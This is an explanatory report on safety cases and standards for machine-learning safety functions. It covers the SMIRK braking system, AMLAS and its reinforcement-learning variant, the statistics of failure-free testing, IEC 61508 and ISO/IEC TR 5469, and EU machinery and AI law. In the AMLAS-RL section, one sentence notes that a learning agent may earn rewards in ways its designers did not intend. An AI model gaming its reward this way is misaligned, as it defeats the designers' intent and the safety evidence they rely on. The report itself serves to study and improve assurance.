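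In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published an early complete safety case for a pedestrian-braking system's neural network, along with its code and data. The system, SMIRK, exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They built it so that other researchers could examine a complete safety argument, which carmakers rarely publish.

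If SMIRK's radar detects an object less than 4 seconds from a collision, the network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an anomaly detector (an unusual-input monitor like the one in the landing study) checks whether the image resembles the training data. A few conventional rules then reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air. The car brakes only if the image passes every step, so the anomaly detector and the rules can cancel braking but never start it. They protect against "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something other than a pedestrian, but they make missed pedestrians more likely.

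### The six stages of AMLAS

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Developers work through its six stages as they build the component, returning to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem.

| Stage | What the developers have to settle | Main records |
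|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements the learned component must meet | Descriptions of the system, component and operating domain; the requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | How to express them as measurable performance and robustness | Detailed requirements; results of reviewing them |
| 3. Data | What the data must contain, and whether they do | Data requirements; three datasets; a log of how the team made them |
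| 4. Learning | Which model to use, and why | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Whether the model meets its requirements on data its developers have not seen | Verification log and results |
| 6. Deployment | Whether the requirements still hold in the complete system | Test scenarios and results; a log of erroneous behaviour |

The full list has 34 items. Each stage ends with an argument, drawn as a diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in its operating domain. One explicit assumption is that these are the right requirements, and the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify it.

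Designers account for checks at the first stage. Hawkins and colleagues note that redundancy from components without machine learning may reduce what must be shown about the learned component. Designers should also consider anyone who could oversee the component or take over from it, including that person's tendency to trust automation too much.

### From two hazards to a set of percentages

SMIRK's hazard analysis covers both ways the system can fail. Missing a pedestrian is very severe, but the team rated it highly controllable because the driver can brake. Ghost braking, in which the system brakes when no pedestrian is there, can also be fatal, and the team judged that the driver could not counteract it.

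The team thus counted the driver as a check on missed pedestrians, and that rating needs evidence. A driver who is watching the road will usually brake before SMIRK has to. The system matters most when a collision is seconds away and the driver has not braked, and such drivers are more likely than average to be looking elsewhere. The safety case does not estimate how likely these drivers are to miss a pedestrian, which is the probability that matters here. The team did at least set requirements for the network that address both hazards.

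SMIRK as a whole must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. No network can guarantee that, so in the second stage the team translated the requirement into percentage targets. For example, the component must detect pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 percent and miss no more than 7 percent within 50 metres. It must do so regardless of a pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose. People sitting or lying in the road are outside its scope.

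This translation is the weakest step in the argument. Hawkins and colleagues want the system's requirements to state what risk is acceptable, based on something like an existing system or a standard. SMIRK's percentages come largely from earlier research on pedestrian detection, and the 93 percent comes from an example in AMLAS. The team tested whether the figures were workable but did not derive them from a tolerable number of collisions. Pai, by contrast, derived the limit for the airport sign alert from an aviation safety objective. Even if SMIRK's network meets every percentage, it is therefore still unknown how many people the car would hit.

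### Eight simulated people

For the third stage, the team wrote 20 data requirements under four headings that AMLAS prescribes: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Under one requirement, the data must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres. Another limits how loosely the labelled box may fit around a person.

The team then generated all the images in the simulator. Eight human figures each went through 616 scripted scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road. The team deliberately limited the operating domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

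Three of the figures went into the development data and two into the internal test data. The team kept the last three for verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Dividing the images by figure makes for a stricter test than dividing them at random, which would have put almost identical images of the same walk into both training and verification.

The simulator made labelling exact and easy, but it contained only what the team added. The training data therefore included very few objects other than pedestrians. Borg and colleagues found that the network needed images of cylinders in its training data before it could distinguish people from simple shapes. A real country road also has dogs, signposts and bin bags, and the published results cannot show how the network would respond to them.

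### Who the component missed

In the fourth stage, the team trained a standard detector, YOLOv5s, and recorded its settings. They set the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian so that false detections would occur in at most 0.1 percent of the development images. On the internal test data, which had new figures and shapes, the rate was 0.42 percent, so the team needed the anomaly detector to meet the requirement.

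For the fifth stage, engineers from another company in the project, who had not worked on the network, ran it on 208,884 images that the developers had not used.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
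| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last limit. The written requirement allows 1 percent of sequences, but the results table uses 3 percent. The complete component meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets all its requirements.

The anomaly detector fixed the false detections, but it raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of men, and the only man in the verification data was the construction worker. The anomaly detector had learned what was normal from three figures, none of them dressed for roadwork, so it probably classified some images of him as an unknown object.

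AMLAS requires a log of such errors so that the rest of the vehicle can allow for them. SMIRK's log lists distant children, people partly outside the image, and the anomaly detector's poor performance within 10 metres, where the team switched the detector off, but the log does not mention the construction worker.

Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps ignoring it, however clear the later images are, so a mistaken rejection can also last. This response is considered acceptable in the safety case because the driver is still in control. The argument for the network therefore relies again on the driver, who may not have seen the pedestrian.

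### Tests of the complete system

In the sixth stage, the team tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with simple shapes. They chose the scenarios so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, appeared in at least one. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10 percent. SMIRK started braking for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes.

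The system avoided a collision in 23 of the original 25 pedestrian scenarios. In the worst case, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at almost full speed. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start would have slowed the car to about 6 metres per second, so there may have been a delay outside the network. The scenario still counted as a pass because the requirement was only to start braking, so the evidence about a component can be entirely favourable even when the vehicle fails to protect the pedestrian.

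### What the Navy study would still ask

The choice described at the start comes from a US Navy study, *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021). The study lists five items for designers to document when neither a person nor conventional technology can provide "checks and balances". SMIRK's documents address some of these items.

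| Item | What SMIRK's documents answer | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, including the expected success rate | Error log; miss rates by distance, sex and age | The construction worker; the success rate on real roads |
| How the team generated the data, and whether the sources are valid | Fully synthetic, with reproducible scripts | Whether simulated images represent real ones |
| Where the data came from, and whether there are enough | The simulator; checks that the data cover the narrow domain | Why three figures are enough for training |
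| Outside review of the data | Formal inspection by the project's partners; public data | A review by someone outside the project |
| Outside validation of the success rate against similar functions in industry | Tests by a separate company within the project | An outside test; a comparison with other products |

The documents are strongest on how the team built the system and weakest on outside scrutiny. The team published everything, which partly makes up for this because anyone can repeat the tests. A carmaker that keeps its data secret would have to hire an outside reviewer to get the same scrutiny.

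The Navy study also gives no method for working out whether there are enough data or what success rate to expect, though it includes both questions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes attaching each piece of evidence, including the origin of the training data, to an explicit claim. A claim about a success rate has to include a number, and statistics determines how much testing is needed to support it.

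### The rule of three

Suppose a network passes n tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were above the limit, the network would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test. The 3,000 scenes for the warehouse detector come from the same calculation. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. If the network fails once, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the team needs about 47,000 demands. If it fails twice, the team needs about 63,000.

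The tests also have to be independent, and images from a video are not. SMIRK's verification data contain 202,712 images of pedestrians, but they come from 1,848 scripted scenarios with three human figures. If the component had missed nobody, the upper limit would have depended on what the team counted as a demand:

| One demand is | n | Upper limit with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| An image | 202,712 | 1 in 68,000 |
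| A scenario | 1,848 | 1 in 620 |
| A human figure | 3 | 63% |

(With only three demands, 3 ÷ n is no longer a good approximation, so the last row uses the exact formula.)

The right row depends on what causes the failures. If random camera noise caused them, each image would be a new chance to fail. If the cause is a pedestrian's clothing, further images of the same person add almost nothing. The anomaly detector's trouble with the construction worker suggests that clothing matters.

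SMIRK's results confirm that misses come in groups. With the network alone, 201 of the 152,395 five-image sequences contained two or more misses, whereas about 3 would have if the misses had occurred at random.

Statisticians correct for such grouping by dividing the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per scenario and ρ is the correlation between failures in the same scenario. SMIRK has about 110 images per scenario, so even a correlation of 0.1 would make its 202,712 images equivalent to about 17,000 independent ones. A team cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios instead of images.

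The tests of the complete system support much weaker claims. SMIRK started braking in all 50 pedestrian tests, which puts an upper limit of about 6 percent on its probability of failing to brake. That limit is optimistic because half the tests were slightly altered copies of the others.

### When the test does not resemble the road

A success rate also holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. The network alone missed 165 pedestrians within 50 metres. It also missed 165 pedestrians at the edge of the image, or 16 percent of the 1,031 edge images. These are probably the same 165 images, which would mean the network missed almost nobody elsewhere. On a road where hedges hide people until the last moment, half the relevant images might show someone at the edge. The same network would then miss about 8 percent of pedestrians, above the 7 percent limit.

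SMIRK's scenarios also form a regular grid in which every combination of speed and direction is equally common. The grid helps find gaps, but pedestrians do not behave in such even proportions. Hawkins and colleagues go further and ask the verification team to collect difficult cases that might break the model. These cases reveal weaknesses, but their failure rate is a poor estimate of the failure rate in ordinary driving. A team that wants to document both the weaknesses and the ordinary failure rate therefore needs a second set of cases, sampled at random from the conditions the car will meet.

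Repeated attempts can also invalidate the statistics. Suppose a team trains 20 networks that are all slightly too unreliable, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing the test by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes. This is a good reason to keep verification data hidden from the developers, as AMLAS does. After a failed verification, a team that retrains the network should test it on new data.

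### A component that learns by trial and error

AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives rewards, so its choices determine what data it sees. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and call the result AMLAS-RL.

The data stage changes most, with three plans replacing the three datasets. The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see. The requirements have to cover whole sequences of actions, because a single steering command is rarely safe or unsafe by itself. For the same reason, the error log records the sequence of events that led to a failure. The development log has to record the reward function, since an agent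 can find ways to earn rewards that its designers did not intend.

Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal before its energy ran out. It also had to avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. The developers' own tests met all the requirements. The verification team then ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle:

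| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The safety case is unfinished because the vehicle failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the data stage.

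Even the passing results are weaker evidence than they seem. With 500 trials, the margin of error on 60.8 percent is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be below 60. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, and many missions could have exceeded 20 steps even though the average was 15.5.

Imrie and colleagues also describe a later safety case that builds on SMIRK. Sivakumar and colleagues wrote it in 2024 for a reinforcement-learning component on the Quanser QCar, a physical vehicle platform. Their work went beyond simulation alone, but they applied only three of the AMLAS stages, and only after the component existed, when it is harder to change a requirement or collect different data.

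### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

Critics of safety cases, including Leveson, object that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of successful flights was safe anyway.

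SMIRK's safety case shows some signs of the same problem. Its top claim was in the template before the team had any results. The paper applies a looser limit than the written requirement, and the conclusion that all requirements are met does not account for an almost eighteenfold increase in missed pedestrians at close range. The team published the numbers that reveal these problems, so nothing here suggests bad faith, but a reader who looked only at the diagrams would not notice them.

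Following a respected method is not enough to show that the network is safe either. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) acknowledges that its own assurance objectives for autonomous systems have a stronger basis in theory than in practice and are not yet "proven through use".

One remedy is independent review. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence for more critical components, up to separate organisations for development and verification. The delivery vehicle study shows that this can work, because the verification team's harder tests changed the result from a pass to a failure. The study would have benefited from another reviewer, though, because its printed formulas for checking the vehicle mathematically swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. Taken literally, they require a crash in at least 60 percent of missions. This is probably a misprint, since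 the results make sense only with the codes reversed, but a reviewer should catch it before anyone relies on the proof.

Another remedy is to write the counter-arguments into the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby call them defeaters and want whoever writes the case to answer each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. For SMIRK, a reviewer might have written that the anomaly detector will reject people whose clothes are missing from the training data. To answer, the team would have had to compare the miss rates for each figure before and after adding the detector, and would have found the problem in its own results.

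Data from operation are harder to dismiss. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a shadow deployment, in which the new component runs in real conditions while another system stays in control. A carmaker could record each time a driver brakes for a pedestrian whom the network has not detected. This would leave out pedestrians whom both the driver and the network missed, so someone would also have to review a random sample of the video. If 1,000 cars each met one relevant situation a week, they would collect the 30,000 demands needed to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 in about seven months, provided the situations were varied enough to count as independent. The carmaker could also state in advance how many misses would make it withdraw the claim.

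## Safety functions in machinery: IEC and ISO documents and European law

Engineers who protect workers from industrial machines start from a numerical limit in IEC 61508 or a standard based on it, whereas SMIRK's developers had no tolerable number of collisions from which to derive their accuracy targets. Standards bodies and the European Union are now adding rules for safety functions that learn from data.

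In a hypothetical factory cell with one open side, a robot arm moves metal castings. A camera watches the floor in front of the opening, and a neural network stops the arm when it detects a person within 3 metres. In the first version of the cell, a light curtain (a row of infrared beams between two posts) also spans the opening. When anything interrupts a beam, a conventional circuit stops the arm. In the second version, the owner has removed the curtain because forklifts kept tripping it, so only the neural network can stop the arm.

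The curtain works as a check only if it is far enough from the arm. If the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the curtain has to be at least that far from the furthest point the arm can reach. The curtain also detects people only as they cross it, so a colleague who restarts the arm could injure someone already inside the cell.

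### Integrity levels and their failure targets

IEC 61508 defines a safety function as one that achieves or maintains a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. Here the function is to stop the arm before a person reaches it. A risk assessment gives each function a safety integrity level, and the standard sets failure targets for each level on two scales:

| Level | Needed at most once a year: probability of failing when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
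|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

People walk up to the cell many times a day, so the right-hand column applies. If the assessment calls for SIL 2 and ten people approach every hour, the function may fail on no more than one approach in 10 million. For a light curtain, a manufacturer can support this figure with the known failure rates of the parts and a circuit that tests itself and stops the arm when it finds a fault.

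For the network, the rule of three requires 30 million independent approaches without a miss, which would take one cell about 340 years. SIL 1 requires a tenth as many approaches. A company with 100 such cells could collect them in about four months, if they were varied enough to count as independent.

The targets are an imperfect fit for a network because engineers calculate them mainly for hardware that fails at random, and a network's misses, like the airport sign reader's, are not random breakdowns. For design mistakes, the standard instead prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) nevertheless argues that engineers should give the network a failure probability and a share of the permitted dangerous failures. If the network got half of the failures permitted at SIL 2 and the camera, processor and relay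 got the rest, the network could miss one approach in 20 million.

The paper also objects to simply counting classification errors, since some matter more than others. Mistaking a worker for a forklift is harmless if the arm stops for both, but mistaking a worker for the floor could be fatal. A correct answer can also be a kind of error if the input lay outside the domain the network was trained for. For example, detecting someone during a power cut is luck and should not count towards the network's success rate.

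### One line about AI in the current standard

The software part of the current edition of IEC 61508 (2010) has a single line about AI in a table of design techniques. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), this line means that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. On this reading, the camera could guard the cell alone at SIL 1, but not at SIL 2 without special justification.

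The line's title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", suggests that it covers only AI that repairs faults in a system, not AI that detects people. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, since a team may still use the technique if it explains why during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

Machine builders usually meet these rules through other standards. *AI at work* (2021) traces the two main ones for machine controls, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, back to IEC 61508. It also describes a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI, which for safety-critical functions only referred designers to classic safety functions such as light barriers.

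### How TR 5469 classifies a design

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it informs designers but sets no requirements. It covers protective devices but not two other ways to reduce risk: making the machine inherently safe, for example with an arm too slow and weak to hurt anyone, and giving users information.

The classification has two parts. The first, the usage level, depends on the role the AI plays:

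| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions automatically in a safety-related system | The camera alone stops the arm |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making its decisions | A network reports dirt on the curtain's lenses |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions by the resulting function | A tool helps to develop the stop program |
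| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The camera stops the arm before people reach the curtain |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A network on another computer counts castings |

The levels resemble the US military's software control categories, but the second part, which classifies technology by how far existing methods can assure it, has no counterpart there. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gap. Class III covers technology for which they cannot identify such methods. One product can contain several classes. For example, the program libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

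Class I technology can follow existing standards at every usage level. Class II technology at levels A to C needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which each team must put together. For Class III at those levels, the drafters knew of no suitable methods in 2024. At level D, existing methods suffice for all three classes. The scheme allows the AI to keep learning in service only at this level.

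### Classifying the two cells

With the curtain in place, the camera belongs at level C rather than D. The curtain works whatever the network does, but the camera changes how often people reach the curtain while the arm is moving. The drafters' example of level C is an AI technique that changes the demand on a safety system.

This level applies only if failure of the AI is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The designers therefore have to show that the curtain alone meets the whole SIL 2 target. If they need the camera's early stops to reach the target, the camera is part of the safety function.

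Without the curtain, the camera is at level A1. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged national edition of TR 5469, includes a similar example. A mobile robot carries materials around a warehouse, and a neural network turns its camera images into a map of distances. A conventional program checks the map and stops the motor if anything is too close. The document places the network at A1 and in Class II, and leaves the rest of the stop function to existing standards.

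The example reaches Class II by listing properties the network should have, such as robustness to disturbed images, and finding methods to demonstrate each one. To show that the network is verifiable, a team would define what counts as a correct output, measure performance on single pixels, images and sequences, and decide in advance when to stop testing. The example works through only this property and states that the same analysis applies to the others. It gives no miss rate or number of test images, so a team could follow it closely and still not know whether its camera meets SIL 2.

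Choosing a level can be difficult even with an independent backup. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed an AI system for use while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leakage rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate conventional system shuts everything down when the gas reaches its flammable limit. The paper assigns the AI to level D because it is not part of that shutdown.

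Level C seems a better fit, since the forecast is meant to make shutdowns rarer. Suppose leaks would trigger the shutdown once a year, and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands. A dangerous release would then occur about once in 1,000 years. If operators use the forecasts to prevent nine in ten of these leaks from triggering the shutdown, a release would occur about once in 10,000 years. Designers who need the lower rate are relying on the AI. The forecasts could also make releases more frequent, if operators delay acting because a forecast is reassuring.

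### Backup, supervisor and redundant models

TR 5469 describes three architectures for containing a learned component's failures, which designers can combine.

The first is a conventional backup, which either takes over from the AI, as in Simplex, or turns off the power, as the curtain does. The monitor that triggers the backup may use AI, but its designers then have to justify how independent it is of the component it checks.

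In the second, a conventional supervisor limits what the AI may command. In the robot cell, the network could output a speed for the arm, and a program using a laser scanner could cap it. The cap has to allow for the time the arm takes to stop. Suppose the arm moves at 2 metres per second, the controls react in 0.1 seconds and the arm then slows at 5 metres per second squared. The arm travels 0.6 metres before it stops, and a person walking towards it covers 0.8 metres in that time. Together they cover 1.4 metres, so a rule that stops the arm when someone is 1 metre away would act too late. If the arm moved at 1 metre per second, they would cover only about 0.7 metres.

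A cap can also remove the reason for using AI. The owner wants a camera because it can tell forklifts from people. The scanner can't tell them apart, so its cap would slow the arm for forklifts too. The drafters warn that if the limits are too simple, the AI ends up behaving like the limiter.

The third architecture combines the outputs of several models in a conventional program. To make shared mistakes less likely, the drafters suggest varying the teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. Suppose three networks watch the cell, any one of them can stop the arm, and each misses one approach in 1,000. If they failed independently, all three would miss only one approach in a billion. But if one approach in 10,000 involves a posture that none of them recognises, the system misses at least that fraction of approaches, which is 1,000 times the SIL 2 limit in the example.

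The document allows a team to use simulations to argue that redundant networks have no failures in common. That argument is weak unless the simulations include unusual postures, and the team may not know which ones to include.

They also caution that human supervisors may not reduce the risk enough and can add to it. In their example, an automated car is driving slowly because of black ice. The driver doesn't notice the ice, cannot see why the car is going so slowly, and takes over. Unlike the Tempe driver, who intervened too late, this driver overrides a car that is behaving correctly.

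### The revision of IEC 61508 and the unfinished specification

The third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on the final text of Part 1, the general requirements, closed on November 13, 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists that part as in development. Part 3, on software, is at the same stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

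The draft third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the classes from TR 5469. According to BSI's consultation page *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope of Part 3, also published by BSI, names all three classes without that condition. The final text may have removed this difference. IEC (2026) lists a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems among the changes to Part 3.

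TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is also unfinished. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. Comments on the committee draft of the examples closed on April 11, 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project listing, and Flehmig and colleagues still cited the specification as a committee draft in October. If the new IEC 61508 comes out first, the main standard for a team with a Class II camera will refer to requirements that are not yet final.

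ISO/IEC describes the scope of the specification as "requirements and guidance" on processes, methods and architectures. The specification covers AI inside a safety function, as in the cell without a curtain, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, as in the cell with a curtain. For Class II technology, each team now has to put together its own set of requirements. The specification would replace these with a common set, which an assessor could check. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, AI experts and functional safety experts are writing the specification in a joint working group.

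### Where safety engineers disagree

Engineers disagree about whether leaving AI out of a safety function is the cautious choice. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, writes that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk. Kindermann expects that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use it. Some colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for simpler applications with fewer inputs.

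A second dispute concerns functions below SIL 1, which reduce risk by less than a factor of ten. The draft of IEC 61508 leaves out systems that need no more than this, and some engineers want only light rules for them. Kindermann is wary of developers who feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour", and would still ask them for managed requirements, version control and proof that the concept works. This matters for the first cell, because developers might not be asked for any of this when a camera only supplements a curtain.

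The revision as a whole has also been contentious. When the first committee draft came out, Ladkin (2022) predicted in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy", but did not single out AI.

### What European law requires on paper

Two European laws affect the robot cell. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. The AI Act of 2024 has applied in stages, and its rules for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027.

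In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to move that date to August 2, 2028. They also agreed that the Act would no longer apply directly to machinery and that the European Commission could add corresponding requirements under the Machinery Regulation. The agreement has no legal force until both institutions adopt it, so manufacturers should check the Official Journal for the final dates and treatment of machinery. The Act's duties still matter because any requirements the Commission adds will probably be modeled on them.

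| Duty in the AI Act | What the provider of a high-risk system has to do | In the cell without a curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them by design where possible, control the rest, and keep the analysis up to date | Analyse missed people, including those crouching or carrying loads |
| Technical documentation | Describe the design, the data and their origin, the tests, the accuracy and the known limits, and keep the file for ten years | Record who appears in the training images and the miss rate for each condition |
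| Human oversight | Enable people to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it | Provide a stop button, and train staff to test the camera and recognise when it is unreliable |

The human oversight duty does not require a measured miss probability. A manufacturer could satisfy much of the text by providing a stop button and good instructions, even though nobody could press the button in time to protect a person walking towards the arm.

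The Machinery Regulation has a special category for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Their manufacturers cannot certify them alone and must involve an independent body, for example to examine the design. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the category includes a network that learned its behaviour but stops learning before sale. A cautious manufacturer would settle this with the independent body early.

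The regulation also sets design rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with some autonomy. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. It must also be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. An investigator could use these records to see what the camera detected before an accident.

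The owner who removed the curtain may have taken on these duties too. Under the regulation, someone who substantially modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer did not foresee becomes responsible for it as a manufacturer. Replacing a curtain with a camera wired into the safety controls would probably count as such a modification.

### Whether a conventional check reduces the legal duties

Under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the duties depend on whether the learned component performs a safety function, and neither law reduces them gradually for better checks. The Machinery Regulation's special category covers components that ensure safety functions. The AI Act's definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people. A machine component that meets this definition is high-risk if it also needs an independent assessment under the product rules.

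If the curtain provides all the protection required, the camera in the first cell probably falls outside both definitions, because the curtain would stop the arm even if the network failed. The manufacturer must still assess the risks of the whole machine and should explain in the file why the camera has no safety function. If the curtain covered only part of the opening, the camera would be a safety component with the full set of duties, even though the curtain would make the cell safer and the AI Act accepts backup systems as a way to achieve robustness.

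The manufacturer could also easily lose the exemption by later letting the camera restart the arm automatically once the area looks clear. The curtain cannot detect a worker who is already inside the cell, so if the network also fails to detect that worker, the arm starts moving beside them. The camera therefore performs a safety function even with the curtain in place, and its level under TR 5469 changes from C to A1.
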